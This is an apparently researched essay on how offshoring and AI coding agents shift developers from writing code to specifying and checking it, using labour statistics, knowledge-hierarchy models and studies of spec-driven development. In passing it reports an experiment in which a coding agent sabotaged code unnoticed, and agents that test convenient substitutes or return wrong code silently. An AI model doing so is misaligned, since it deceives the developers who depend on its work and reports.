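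Software engineers score 74, which means that they need to work near their team, although the whole team could move. Tambe and Hitt's study therefore counts them as hard to move, even at its lowest cut-off of 75. Official descriptions of the occupation include designing software, so some of the growth in hard-to-move jobs may have been in design work, as Eini's forecast for AI would suggest. But the study can't separate that from growth in sales, management or network support.

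It also misses changes within a job. If a programmer in Ohio spent 1995 writing code and 2006 writing instructions for a team in Pune and checking its work, but kept the same title, the data would show no change. Tambe and Hitt acknowledge this limitation and think such changes were probably important. It is a serious gap for the question of whether developers become specifiers, because that forecast is largely about people who keep their jobs but do different work.

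### People who lost work to offshoring

The 2007 survey project also questioned 6,704 full-time employees across occupations. About 8 percent of the IT workers said offshoring had displaced them at some point, compared with slightly over 4 percent of all workers. If most firms started offshoring around 2000, as Tambe and Hitt assume, offshoring displaced about 1 percent of IT workers a year. Ordinary staff turnover in IT departments at the time was 10 to 15 percent a year, so offshoring accounted for a small share of job changes.

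That number is probably too low, since the survey covered only people with full-time jobs in late 2007. It missed programmers who had lost their jobs to offshoring and were still unemployed, had retired early or had found only part-time work. The figure is also an average for all of IT, and programmers presumably did worse than network administrators.

Some firms kept displaced workers in other positions, more often when the old job had involved personal contact. Tambe and Hitt infer that firms held on to workers with interpersonal or management skills, which were hard to find abroad. This is the survey's closest evidence of a path from technical work into coordination, but the result covers all occupations together. Within IT, jobs differed too little in Blinder's scores to show any effect of contact on who was displaced.

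Age was the only clear risk factor among the IT workers, with older people more likely to have been displaced. This may still be consistent with the idea that experienced developers gain when somebody else writes the code. Across all occupations, people with higher salaries and more complex jobs were less likely to be displaced, so seniority in the company may have protected workers even though age did not. By 2007, older workers had also been employed for more of the years since 2000, which gave offshoring more time to affect them.

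### Programmers and developers in the official figures

Fortune (2025) reported that the United States had more than 300,000 programming jobs in 1980, more than 700,000 at the peak in the early 2000s, and only about half of that peak by 2025. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employed full time* series, which is based on a household survey, the number of full-time programmers fell from 689,000 in 2000 to 422,000 in 2022 and 352,000 in 2025. Almost four fifths of that fall had happened by 2022, when AI coding tools were still new, so AI is unlikely to be the main cause.

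More than half of the decline in programmer employment happened between 2000 and 2003, when the dot-com boom collapsed. The crash can't be the whole explanation, because full-time employment in all computer and mathematical occupations fell by about 9 percent in those three years, while employment of programmers fell by 29 percent. Offshoring is an obvious possible explanation for the difference. Another is that employers began giving the same people a different job title.

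The two main official counts of programmers suggest that retitling was important. One is based on a sample of households, in which people describe their own work. The other counts jobs, mainly from employers' reports, and its latest figure is on the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Computer Programmers* page.

| Year | Full-time programmers, reported by households | Programming jobs, reported mainly by employers |
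|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 631,000 | 501,550 |
| 2006 | 540,000 | 396,020 |
| 2024 | 325,000 | 121,200 |

The household figure for programmers was about a quarter higher than the employer figure in 2001 and 2.7 times as high in 2024, even though it leaves out part-time and self-employed programmers. This is most likely because employers have dropped the title faster than workers have stopped calling themselves programmers. Between 2006 and 2024, the number of programmers fell by about 40 percent in the household figures and almost 70 percent in the employer figures.

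The official category of "software engineers" in the early 2000s had become "software developers" by the time of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *May 2011 National Occupational Employment and Wage Estimates by ownership*. The bureau's *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers* page counts 1,717,800 developers in 2025, more than twice the number of software engineers in 2006. Part of that increase must come from rising demand for software, and part from changes in job titles and categories.

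The growth in developers is weak evidence that American software workers moved from coding to specification. The Bureau defines developers as people who analyse what users need and design software, with writing code "not their primary responsibility", and programmers as people who turn the designs into code. If these definitions were literally true, they would fully confirm the forecast, but the country would also have about 14 people designing software for each person writing it, and no industry works like that. Most developers must have been writing a great deal of code themselves. The Bureau acknowledges that some do so instead of instructing programmers, that the two jobs overlap in some businesses, and that programmers may become developers with experience. A programmer who gets the new title is then counted as a developer, though her daily work may not change at all.

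The Bureau expects employment of developers and programmers to keep diverging. Its latest projections, for 2025 to 2035, show developer employment growing by 10 percent and programmer employment shrinking by 7.3 percent, the latter figure as reproduced on WageDex's *Software Developers* page. A year earlier, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) projected that developer employment would grow by 15.8 percent from 2024 to 2034. The technical note to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections* (2026) explains that the method assumes technology will advance about as fast as it has in the past, and warns that the results are unlikely to be reasonable if it advances much faster. Coding agents have improved so quickly since 2023 that this assumption is already doubtful for software.

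## When cheap coders raise the pay of those who direct them, and when they do not

When a firm starts buying cheap code, its developers might expect higher pay because they can apply what they know to many programs instead of only their own. Economists' model of this effect predicts that offshoring does raise pay for developers skilled enough to direct other people. When machines write the code, developers' pay also depends on how good the machines are and what they cost to run.

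### A manager who answers questions

In 2000, the economist Luis Garicano published the basic model, which assumes that experts cannot write down everything they know and so cannot give others a complete plan. It then makes sense for less skilled people to do the routine work and ask an expert only when they get stuck. Economists call such a team a knowledge hierarchy. *Offshoring in a Knowledge Economy* (Antràs, Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg, 2006) applied the idea to teams that cross borders.

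Suppose a programmer can take on one job a month, and every job contains one problem that could stop her. Her skill z is the share of these problems she can solve. A programmer with a skill of 0.6 finishes 60 percent of her jobs unaided and asks her manager about the other 40 percent. Each question takes up a share h of the manager's month (about a week if h = 0.25), even if the manager doesn't know the answer.

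A manager with n programmers receives n(1 − z) questions a month, and dealing with them takes hn(1 − z) of her time. She can add programmers until her month is full, which happens when

hn(1 − z) = 1, or n = 1/[h(1 − z)]

This n is her span of control, the number of people she can direct. With h = 0.25 and z = 0.6, she can direct ten programmers. If their skill z rises to 0.8, they ask half as many questions and she can direct twenty.

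Skill is cumulative in the model, so a more skilled person can solve every problem that a less skilled one can, and some harder ones too. The team therefore finishes every job whose problem the manager can solve, and its output is her skill times n. A manager with a skill of 0.9 gets nine finished jobs a month from the ten programmers and 18 from the twenty. If a finished job sells for 1 and each programmer earns a wage w, she keeps

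n(0.9 − w)

With ten programmers paid 0.7 each, she keeps 2. If their wage falls to 0.6, she keeps 3, so a wage cut of about 14 percent raises her income by half.

### When the programmers are abroad

Antràs and colleagues model two countries of equal population. In the North, skills range evenly from 0 to 1, and in the South they stop at a lower maximum. At first people can form teams only within their own country. Then they can also form teams across the border, and answering a question from abroad takes a manager no more time than answering one from home. Northern managers start to direct southern workers, and some northerners who used to do routine work become managers.

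The table below uses their formulas with h = 0.25 and a highest southern skill of 0.5. It illustrates how the model works and does not estimate real pay.

| Northerner's skill | Income before offshoring | Income after offshoring |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.72, as a programmer | 0.59, as a programmer |
| 0.8 | 0.91, as a programmer | 1.25, as a manager |
| 0.9 | 1.04, as a manager | 1.77, as a manager |
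| 1.0 | 1.82, as a manager | 2.51, as a manager |

The person with a skill of 0.8 fits the usual forecast for developers, since she stops coding, starts directing and earns more. In this example, managers grow from 12 to 30 percent of the northern population. But every northerner with a skill below about 0.71 earns less, including a few of the new managers. The least skilled southerner's income rises from 0.32 to 0.50.

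The best northern manager gains when the border opens, even though her team shrinks from about 32 people to 13. Her most skilled programmers have become managers, and her current ones ask more questions. She earns more because each programmer costs her 0.81 instead of 0.94. Programmers can earn less even with a better manager. A northerner with a skill of 0.65 gets a slightly more skilled manager, but her income falls from 0.85 to 0.78.

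Other assumptions change who loses. Antràs and colleagues found that low-skilled northerners can gain if questions take up a lot of managers' time and southerners are nearly as skilled as northerners, because the South then supplies managers as well as workers. Total output always rises, but in all their calculations at least some low-skilled people in one of the countries lose.

Tambe and Hitt found that programming's share of American IT jobs fell at firms with Indian offices, which fits the model. However, they did not measure pay, and some of the jobs that gained share were in sales or network support, which the model does not include. The model's manager answers questions after somebody gets stuck, whereas Eini's specifier tries to settle them beforehand. Of the four extra costs to clients, the model comes closest to covering knowledge transfer and coordination, and it leaves out writing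 specifications.

### Middle managers who save the top manager's time

Projects like FRONTEND, which kept FINANCE's own staff busy explaining, make it hard to believe that communication costs are the same at home and abroad. A companion paper, *Organizing Offshoring* (Antràs, Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg, 2008), sets a higher communication cost for questions from abroad and allows teams to have a middle layer.

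Suppose that a question costs a northern manager 0.5 of her month if it comes from abroad, but costs a local manager in the South only 0.25. Southern programmers have a skill of 0.6, southern middle managers 0.8 and the northerner 0.9. People who work alone earn their own skill, so programmers will join a team for 0.6 and middle managers for 0.8. The northerner can direct five programmers herself:

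n = 1/[0.5 × (1 − 0.6)] = 5

This leaves her 5 × (0.9 − 0.6) = 1.5. If the programmers take their questions to a middle manager first, the northerner only has to help with the 20 percent of jobs that the middle manager can't solve either. She can then direct ten programmers, who need one middle manager. The team finishes nine jobs, and after paying 6 to the programmers and 0.8 to the middle manager, she keeps 2.2. The supplier's project leader on CORPACCESS, who already knew FINANCE's systems, probably saved FINANCE time in much the same way.

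This arrangement fails if the middle manager can earn as much without the northerner. Suppose managers of purely southern teams can also answer a question in 0.25 of a month. The middle manager could then direct ten local programmers and keep 10 × (0.8 − 0.6) = 2. If she demands that much, the northerner has only 1 left and is better off directing five programmers herself. So people skilled enough to be middle managers attract offshoring to a country with poor communications, but where communications are good they may prefer to set up local firms.

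Antràs and colleagues looked for this pattern in 122 countries, using averages for 1993 to 2002. They measured offshoring by foreign direct investment as a share of GDP, and middle skills by enrolment in secondary schools. Among the 93 countries with poor communications, those with enrolment 10 percentage points higher had investment about 0.4 points of GDP higher. Among the other 29, the same difference in enrolment went with investment 3.6 points lower. Primary schooling showed no such pattern. The signs agree with the model, but foreign investment includes factories and shops that serve the local market, so the result is only indirect evidence about software.

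### When the programmers are machines

Ide and Talamàs (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, added computers to the knowledge hierarchy. In their main version, a machine can do whatever a person of the same skill can do, including working alone, working under a manager and answering other people's questions. All machines have the same skill because every firm can rent the best model. Ide and Talamàs assume there are more machines than people have time to direct, but fewer than there are jobs worth doing.

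These assumptions fix the price of machine time. Since people cannot direct all the machines, some machines must work alone. A machine with skill z that works alone finishes a share z of its jobs, so its owner earns z, and would not rent it to a director for less. Competition between owners keeps them from charging more. A director with a skill of 0.9 therefore pays z for each machine and keeps

(0.9 − z)/[h(1 − z)]

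Worked out for h = 0.25, with the last column showing what she would earn if machine time were free and a finished job still sold for 1:

| Machine's skill | Machines she can direct | Finished jobs | Cost of machine time | Her income | Her income if machine time were free |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 10 | 9 | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 20 | 18 | 16 | 2 | 18 |
| 0.9 | 40 | 36 | 36 | 0 | 36 |

As the machines improve, she can direct more of them and finish more jobs, but her income falls. She can deal with four questions a month, because each takes a quarter of her time. When the machines have a skill of 0.6, she can solve three quarters of the problems that defeat them, so she solves three a month and earns 3. At 0.8 she can solve only half, so she earns 2. At 0.9 she can solve none. She would stop directing before that point, because she can always earn 0.9 by working alone.

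We have to work out everyone's income together to see whether she is better off than before the machines arrived. The next table shows these incomes for the northern population of the offshoring example, again with h = 0.25.

| Person's skill | No machines | Machines at 0.6 | Machines at 0.8 | Machines at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.72 | 0.52 | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| 0.8 | 0.91 | 2.00 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
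| 0.9 | 1.04 | 3.00 | 2.00 | 0.90 |
| 1.0 | 1.82 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 |

The person with a skill of 0.8 does very well when the machines are at 0.6, because she stops programming and directs ten of them. Once they reach her level, she earns less than she did before AI. Ide and Talamàs prove that this always happens to people whose skill equals the machines'. Because machines have been improving quickly, the columns can also be read left to right as years, and for people like her the promotion to director would be temporary. The bottom row is an extreme case, because nobody can solve every problem.

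In the model, AI differs most from offshoring in the skills of the workers it adds. Offshoring adds people with a range of skills, none higher than those of the most skilled worker in the South, while AI adds the equivalent of a very large number of workers at a single skill level, which can rise above any particular person's. Ide and Talamàs argue that no movement of jobs or people could have the same effect, because large human populations always vary in what they know.

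Less skilled people lose at first, even if they keep their jobs. Without machines, the person with a skill of 0.3 takes her questions to a manager with a skill of 0.94. With machines at 0.6, her manager has a skill of only 0.68, because the best managers have switched to directing machines. Ide and Talamàs think something similar is happening in investment banking, where researchers found that AI distanced junior analysts from senior partners. The least skilled gain once the machines are good enough to answer their questions cheaply, as the last column shows. The model treats everyone's skill as fixed, though, so it leaves out what junior people fail to learn when they have less contact with experts, and what directors learn through practice.

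Measuring skill on a single scale may make the prospects of directors look worse than they are. On such a scale, a machine with a skill of 0.9 can solve everything that a person with the same skill can, so she has nothing to add. Suppose instead that her knowledge is unrelated to the machine's, so that she can solve 90 percent of the problems it can't. With 40 machines she would finish 39.6 jobs, pay 36 for machine time and keep 3.6. Software is probably somewhere between these cases. A general-purpose model has been trained on far more code than any developer has read, but it can't take account of an online shop's unwritten habits until somebody explains them. If that is right, knowledge that the machines lack will protect a director's income better than programming skill.

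*The Impact of AI on Global Knowledge Work* (2025), by the same two economists, models an advanced and an emerging economy, with all the computers in the advanced one. Machines that can only match routine workers reduce the advanced economy's net exports of problem-solving, and may turn it into an importer. According to IESE Business School's *Will AI upend the offshoring of global knowledge work?* (2026), this happens because firms in emerging economies can use such machines too, and their most skilled people then move up to problem-solving. More sophisticated machines strengthen the advanced economy's lead. So basic coding agents could help developers in Bangalore move into directing work as readily as developers in Boston, while better ones would favour the economy that has the computers.

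### If machine time is nearly free

If machine time were free and the price of a finished job stayed the same, a director's income would rise from 9 to 18 as the machines improved from 0.6 to 0.8. A single firm might benefit from this for a while. But its competitors can use the same free machines, and if the machines can deliver finished work alone, customers have no reason to pay the old price.

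Ide and Talamàs also consider the case in which there is more machine time than there are jobs worth doing. Everyone less skilled than the machines then becomes unemployed, and the most skilled people specialise in what the machines cannot do. By the same arithmetic as before, a director with a skill of 0.9 can charge only for raising the share of jobs done from 80 to 90 percent, because customers can have the first 80 percent done for nothing. The director earns 2 over twenty jobs, the same as when machine time was expensive. The rest of the gain goes to customers instead of to the owners of the computers.

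Garicano (2025), in *Discussion of AI in the Knowledge Economy*, argues that once machine time is free, the outcome depends on whether the machines can work alone. If they can, and are better than nearly everyone, people contribute nothing, and he leaves open whether this is a dystopia or a utopia. If the machines can only give advice, they help the less skilled most and narrow the wage gap. In the numerical example, an advice-only machine with a skill of 0.8 raises the income of a person with a skill of 0.3 from 0.72 to 0.80, but lowers the income of a person with a skill of 0.9 from 1.04 to 0.96, because fewer people need her answers. Garicano cites experiments with 4,867 developers in which those who used an AI coding assistant completed about 26 percent more tasks, and the less experienced gained most. That fits the advice-only case, but the experiments tested an assistant, not an agent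 that carries out whole jobs.

Coding agents in 2026 fall somewhere between advisers and fully autonomous workers. They write code themselves, but many firms would hesitate to use it without a person's approval. A bank may require a named employee to approve every change to its payment software, so that someone is accountable for mistakes. The model leaves out this liability. It assumes that a failed job earns nothing, but a faulty refund component can pay thousands of customers twice.

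If nobody accepts a machine's work without a director, machines without one stand idle and the price of machine time falls towards the cost of running them. A rule that a person must approve the code would therefore keep directors in demand and stop the owners of machines from charging what the machines could earn alone. With machines priced at 0.8, a director could keep almost 18 if the price of a finished job held.

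That condition may not hold, because she would be producing twenty times as much as she could alone, and so would other directors. If the price of a job fell by 95 percent, she would be back at 0.9. How far the price falls depends on how much more software people buy when it is cheaper. A director whose customers trust her, or who owns the business, may keep her prices up for longer than one who sells her time by the hour.

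### How many agents one developer can direct

Most people who use coding agents still direct very few at once. Jellyfish Research's *Measuring AI Agent Concurrency* analysed 30 days of usage data from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and counted the most sessions each user ran at the same time. The peak was one or two sessions for 84 percent of users, three for 11.4 percent, and four or more for 4.7 percent.

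Enthusiasts run more coding-agent sessions at once. For *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 people at a Microsoft research organisation who regularly worked with several sessions at once. Eight of them usually ran three, and participants' maximums ranged from three to eight. One person also described sending small, isolated problems to 20 sessions in the cloud. At OpenAI, which makes the coding agent Codex, most engineers could comfortably manage three to five sessions. Beyond that they forgot which session was doing what, and their productivity fell. Laycock (2026), chief technology officer of the software consultancy Thoughtworks, writes in *The Conductor Developer* that engineers have told her they run eight, ten or twelve agents before they become the bottleneck. She compares this to her own job, in which she rarely produces the work herself and spends her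 day deciding where her attention should go.

The participants in these reports were unusually keen on agents, except in the Jellyfish data, and nobody checked how good the resulting software was. The numbers also don't measure the model's span of control. A span of twenty means that one director has enough time to direct twenty programmers. An agent may finish a programmer's monthly job in an afternoon, so a developer with three sessions open could be directing the work of many more than three people. For this reason, Ide and Talamàs count machines in units of human working time, and they cite an estimate that AI models work 10 to 100 times as fast as people. At the lower figure, three sessions would match thirty programmers if the sessions never had to wait for the developer.

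They do have to wait, and better tools solve only part of the problem. Long and colleagues built a tool that helps a developer plan parallel tasks and shows which agents need attention. They had 16 developers do matched sets of short coding tasks with and without it. With the tool, the developers completed 63 percent more tasks in the same time and ran about one more agent at peak. But they did not feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting an agent that had gone wrong.

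The model assumes that a programmer knows when she is stuck and asks. Agents often deliver wrong code without any sign of trouble, as FINANCE's suppliers sometimes did, so the director has to check finished jobs as well as answer questions. Adding a checking time c for every job changes the formula to

n = 1/[c + h(1 − z)]

If she spends one working day checking each job (c = 0.05), her span with machines at 0.8 falls from 20 to 10. Even if the machines never failed, this checking would limit her span to 20. She could direct more by checking less, but that is risky. Long and colleagues cite an experiment in which 94 percent of more than 100 developers working with a coding agent did not notice that it had sabotaged their code.

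Developers have begun to hand some of the checking to other agents. Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *The Work Behind Delegation*, watched 19 experienced developers supervise agents on their own projects, and then studied Reddit discussions. Some developers put most of their effort into planning, so that less would go wrong later. Others turned advice they kept repeating into reusable written instructions for agents, or set agents to supervise other agents.

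Agents that supervise other agents resemble the middle managers of the offshoring model, because they deal with problems before these reach the person at the top. Ide and Talamàs see no use for this arrangement, since a machine cannot solve a problem that an equally skilled machine has failed to solve. In practice it may still help, because a separate check can catch a careless mistake even if the checker is no more skilled than the programmer.

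OpenAI has gone further with Symphony, a program that gives every open task on a team's list its own agent. Help Net Security's *OpenAI releases Symphony to automate Codex work through Linear* reports that it also restarts agents that crash or stall, and that engineers review the output. Symphony's developer wrote in frantic.im's *Building Symphony* that he wanted to get past a limit of five sessions per person. The Decoder's *OpenAI says human attention is the bottleneck* reports that the number of accepted code changes rose sixfold on some of the company's teams in the first three weeks. OpenAI sells the agents that Symphony runs, and a count of accepted changes does not measure their size or usefulness. But if the increase is even roughly right, engineers had been spending much of their time on each agent starting it, watching it and nudging it along, which a fairly simple program can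 do.

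## How specifying for a machine differs from specifying for a distant team

Coding agents cost so much less than an offshore supplier that the client's own time becomes nearly the whole cost of a project. In the invented example, the job took the firm's own developers 100 days at 800 a day, or 80,000. If a coding agent replaces the Indian supplier and costs 1,000 instead of 26,000, the firm can spend 79,000 on its own people, or 98.75 days of their time, before the saving disappears.

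| | Indian supplier | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Bill | 26,000 | 1,000 |
| Client days that use up the saving | 67.5 | 98.75 |
| Total cost with 40 client days | 58,000 | 33,000 |
| Share of that total spent on the client's own staff | 55% | 97% |
| Total cost with 80 client days | 90,000 | 65,000 |

With 80 client days, offshoring lost money, but the agent saves the firm 15,000. The agent stops saving money only if specifying and checking take almost as long as the whole job used to. The agent's price hardly matters, since halving it saves 500, less than a day of a developer's time, and multiplying it by five lowers the break-even only to 93.75 days. The cost of the client's staff matters much more. If the work needs experienced people at 1,200 a day, the break-even falls to about 66 days.

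The $1,000 figure is a guess, though a reasonable one. *SWE-INTERACT* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) measured an average cost of $11.80 for an interactive session with Claude Opus 4.8, the most successful model it tested, so $1,000 would pay for about 85 sessions. However, almost three quarters of the measured sessions ended without a correct result, and a real firm would need someone to identify those failures.

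### What happens to each client cost

Coordination changes most. *Spec Kit Agents* (Taghavi and Bhavani, 2026) reports a test in which an agent took about 24 minutes to specify, plan and build a feature. The client has no time difference to work around, no flights to pay for and no contract to negotiate. It can settle in minutes the kind of question that took FINANCE and its suppliers several rounds of calls and emails. Somebody still has to divide up the work and keep track of the sessions.

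With an agent, knowledge transfer becomes almost the same task as specification. An agent normally starts a session with no memory of the last one, so it resembles a supplier that replaces its whole team every day. But explaining things again takes very little effort if the explanation is in a file that the agent reads at the start. Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues interviewed 21 practitioners for *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced* (2026), and several kept their team's conventions and other previously unwritten habits in such files. Offshore clients had to repeat their teaching whenever somebody left, but an agent's users need to write the explanation only once. This works only for knowledge that somebody can put into words. An agent can't learn the warehouse's habits by working near it for a year, as a permanent employee would.

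The main difficulty in specifying for agents is that they often don't ask when something is unclear. Claudino, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The EPIC Framework for Spec-Driven Development*, point out that a colleague told to make a database query "fast" will probably ask how fast, whereas an agent may decide for itself and return code that looks right. One practitioner told them that the team writes "must" instead of "should" because an agent may treat "should" as optional. FINANCE's staff had a similar complaint about programmers who rarely admitted they had not understood something.

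Better guessing solves part of this problem. Raghavendra and colleagues gave agents only a vague first request, and some of the best models covered more than 80 percent of the user's hidden goals in their first plan, although the AI model that graded the plans probably scored them too high. But some requirements are impossible to guess. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents 61 programming tasks in which a simulated user adds requirements over time. Of the 147 groups of later requirements, 85 depended on new information from the user or on something nobody could have known earlier.

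Verification changes least, though it may take even more work. Developers check much of their own code as they write it, and they lose this check when another person or a machine writes the code. One practitioner interviewed by Agarwal and colleagues said that verifying the code took as many hours as before. Another said that an agent could change a thousand lines in one operation, and that they were not going to read them all. Agents test their own work, but they often test the wrong thing. In 75 percent of the failed runs that Feng and colleagues examined, the agent had either skipped a check of what the user would do or tested a convenient substitute. For the online shop, this might mean testing the new function that calculates refunds while the website still uses the old one.

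### Reading the whole codebase

FINANCE's supplier needed help to recover the forgotten rules of the old account system. A coding agent can search a large system in minutes, run parts of it and explain in plain language what they do, so the same project might go better today.

Agents still miss a lot in large systems, a problem Taghavi and Bhavani call "context blindness". An agent writes a plausible plan that refers to files or functions that don't exist, or that ignores the project's conventions. The researchers had the agent collect evidence from the codebase before each phase and added a check of the result afterward. Across 32 features in five open-source projects, the average score from an AI judge rose from 3.51 to 3.66 on a scale from 1 to 5. But when human evaluators compared the two versions of six of the features without knowing which was which, the version without the extra steps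 got 19 votes and the version with them got 8, with 33 ties.

Better code review also can't reveal what the firm wanted if the code does something else. Zietsman (2026) tested this by planting one bug in each of 15 short functions and asking AI models to review them without telling them the rules the code should follow. Claude found all five textbook mistakes, such as a wrong leap-year rule, in every review. Rules from specialised fields were harder. One function broke a rule about which medical codes can be a patient's main diagnosis, and four models each missed it in all five attempts. Another swapped the fuel reserves required for jets and piston aircraft. Claude confidently gave the swapped figures as the official rule in all five reviews, while Google's Gemini caught the mistake every time.

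Zietsman chose the bugs to test his own argument, so these rates are weak evidence about ordinary code. Newer models may also know more published rules. In one early run, the comments in the functions had accidentally been left stating the correct rules. The reviewer compared the code with the comments, and a sentence of specification was enough to expose a bug. Training data can't supply that sentence if the rule exists only inside the firm, like the shop's refunds for broken goods. The research firm Forrester lists business logic, exceptions, records of past decisions and appetite for risk among the things that AI-written software needs, and notes that much of this is held inside the client's organisation. A firm could let an agent search its emails and support tickets, which would probably turn up some unwritten rules. The search would not find knowledge that was only in people's heads,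 which the manager of FINANCE's INTERCHANGE project put at 40 percent.

### Spec-driven development

Many developers now write specifications for agents, much as careful offshore clients did for their suppliers. In spec-driven development, a developer and an agent first write a specification together, and the agent then works from it instead of from chat messages that disappear when the session ends. The practice barely existed before 2025. In July 2026, Agarwal and colleagues found specification files in more than 73,000 public GitHub projects.

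GitHub's own tool for this is called Spec Kit. Smékal (2026), in *Can your AI agent be cheaper*, lists eight parts of a specification based on its template. For the refund rule they might look like this:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Header | Refunds for returned items, draft, with the date |
| User story | A customer wants her money back for an item she returns |
| Acceptance scenarios | Given an item delivered on 1 March, when the customer asks to return it on 31 March, then the shop refunds what she paid |
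| Edge cases | An order arrives in two parcels on two dates |
| Functional requirements | The system must use the original means of payment |
| Key entities | Order, item, parcel, refund |
| Success criteria | No customer gets back more than she paid |
| Assumptions | The delivery company reports the date of every delivery |

The scenarios follow a format called Gherkin, in which "Given" introduces the context, "When" the event and "Then" the expected outcome (*From Law to Gherkin*, 2025). Programs such as Cucumber can link each line to test code, so a scenario that the shop's manager can read can also run as an automatic test.

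Spec Kit has four stages. The developer describes the feature in general terms, and the agent drafts a specification for the developer to review. The agent then writes a plan containing the technical design and the files to change, so much of the architecture ends up there. Next it breaks the plan into tasks, and finally it writes the code for them. The developer can insist on approving the plan before coding starts.

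Amazon's Kiro similarly produces one file each for requirements, design and tasks. It keeps one specification per feature and updates it when the requirements change. Separate "steering files" hold the project's conventions. OpenSpec, from Fission AI, keeps a description of what the system currently does and writes a separate document for each proposed change. It merges the two when the change is finished.

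The sequence resembles the offshoring advice, but developers write less of the specification than the name suggests. Nearly all the practitioners Agarwal and colleagues interviewed let an agent draft it and then reviewed the draft. Most of those who did not build such tools themselves read only part of it or gave the review to another agent. *Is This Code Mine* (2026), a study of student projects, also found that agents wrote most of the specifications. Developers tend to use the method for large new features and skip it for bugs and urgent repairs.

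Specifications easily become outdated. Suppose the law extends the shop's return period to 60 days and a developer asks an agent to change the number in the code. If nobody updates the specification, a later agent may read it and change the number back to 30. In the student projects, only 12 percent of the specifications changed after coding began. In the 266 established projects that Agarwal and colleagues analysed, 81.5 percent of specification files had only one recorded version, though this overstates the neglect because moving a file to another folder erases its recorded history.

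### What the evaluations found

There is little evidence that spec-driven development produces much better code. In Taghavi and Bhavani's test, agents that went straight to coding scored 3.46 out of 5, while agents that went through all of Spec Kit's stages, with a time limit of 90 minutes instead of 40, scored 3.51. Most of the practitioners whom Agarwal and colleagues interviewed thought that specifications made agents more reliable, but they could not separate this from improvements in the models over the same period. One team reported on Reddit that specification-driven runs used two to three times as many tokens, the units AI companies bill by, and took about twice as long. After months of use, the team could not prove that the code was any better.

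Smékal tested the effect of shortening specifications by writing several, with varying detail, for each of five tasks from the cleaned-up version of SWE-bench. An agent using Kimi K3 worked from each specification 15 times at each of three levels of effort, for 2,700 runs in all. Cutting the full specification down to its header and user story raised the cost by 29.7 percent, because the agent had to work out the missing information, but had no clear effect on whether the agent solved the task. Of the individual parts, only the acceptance scenarios made a consistent difference, and the agent needed 7 percent more steps without them.

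These tasks were too easy to show much about quality, since the agent solved four of the five in at least 98 percent of runs. They were also bug repairs, where the existing code already contains much of the answer. A longer specification mainly made the agent cheaper to run, which hardly matters when running it costs only 1,000 in the cost example. The longer specification would be worth writing only if it saved the client's own time.

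On harder tasks, specifications that a computer can run seem to help a little. *CodeSpec* (2026) compares an agent that uses such specifications to four others that use the same model. On 200 tasks that involve building new features, the agent using them passed 49.9 percent of the tests, against 46.1 percent for the next best agent, and completely solved 28 tasks against 26.

Claudino and colleagues scored the specifications of 114 open-source projects. Bug fixes made up 11.8 percent of recorded changes in the top-scoring third and 20.4 percent in the bottom third. But projects in the top third also had a median of 12.5 contributors, against 3 in the bottom third, so team size may explain some of the difference. Results on the density of bugs and security flaws were mixed. They present the link between better specifications and a smaller share of bug fixes as a hypothesis to test.

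The clearest saving so far is in generating tests from requirements that people have already written. Fonseca, Lima and Faria (2025), in *Streamlining Acceptance Test Generation for Mobile Applications Through Large Language Models*, built a system for BMW's phone app, which has more than 170 screens. For 13 real work items, the system read the acceptance criteria that people had written and the code that developers had already changed. It then produced Gherkin scenarios and test programs in an average of 259 seconds per item. Of the 60 scenarios, 56 had the correct form. The system generated 89 tests, filtered out 41 and ran the other 48 successfully. All nine surveyed practitioners, who knew the work items, agreed that the scenarios captured the criteria. Several estimated savings of up to a day.

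Nobody timed people doing the same work by hand, and "correct form" only meant that the necessary keywords were there. The models were small enough to run on a laptop, so a system built in late 2026 would probably do better. A more lasting limitation is that the scenarios drew partly on the finished code. If a developer had counted the 30 days from the order date and the criteria did not mention delivery, the generated test might well have confirmed the mistake. People no longer had to write the tests, but they still had to decide on the criteria and read the scenarios.

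### The objection that specifying cannot come first

Spec-driven development assumes that people can work out what they want before the code exists, which Brooks doubted. He divided the difficulties of software into essential ones, which lie in the ideas behind a program, and accidental ones, which come from expressing those ideas in code. He thought the essential ones were harder, so he expected only marginal gains from making the ideas easier to express, including with the AI of the 1980s.

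In the cost example, the saving depends on how many of the 100 days go to pure coding. If the firm's developers spent 30 days on it, an agent leaves 70, and the job costs 57,000 instead of 80,000. If they spent 60, the agent leaves 40, and the cost falls to 33,000. Eini would accept this arithmetic. But Brooks also described much of programming as "the debugging of the specification", meaning that developers find out while building what they should have specified. While writing the code that reads the delivery date, the programmer discovers that an order can arrive in two parcels. If such discoveries are common, an agent that takes over the 30 days of coding also removes some of the chances to make them, and the remaining work may take more than 70 days.

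In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), the Danish computer scientist Peter Naur argued that the main purpose of programming is for programmers to build a theory of how the program solves the problem, and that the program text is secondary. Someone who has this theory can explain why each part of the program is as it is and how it relates to the outside world, and can see how to fit in a new requirement. Naur described a team that took over another group's compiler to extend it. The new team had full documentation and could ask the original group for advice, but it kept proposing patches that would have ruined the design, while the original group saw at once how the existing structure could support the extensions.

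Naur did not think that better documentation would solve this. Programmers have to recognise which new situations resemble old ones, and *Programming as Theory Building* compares this to recognising faces, tunes or the taste of wine, for which nobody can write down the criteria. According to Naur, a program dies when the team that has its theory breaks up. It may keep running, and people notice its death only when nobody can respond intelligently to a request for a change. FINANCE's old account system was already in roughly that state before anyone sent it to India.

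Naur's argument applies to both offshoring and AI, because in each case the firm ends up with code its own staff did not write. Offshore programmers had a theory of the program until they left, but a developer who approves an agent's specification and tests may never have had one.

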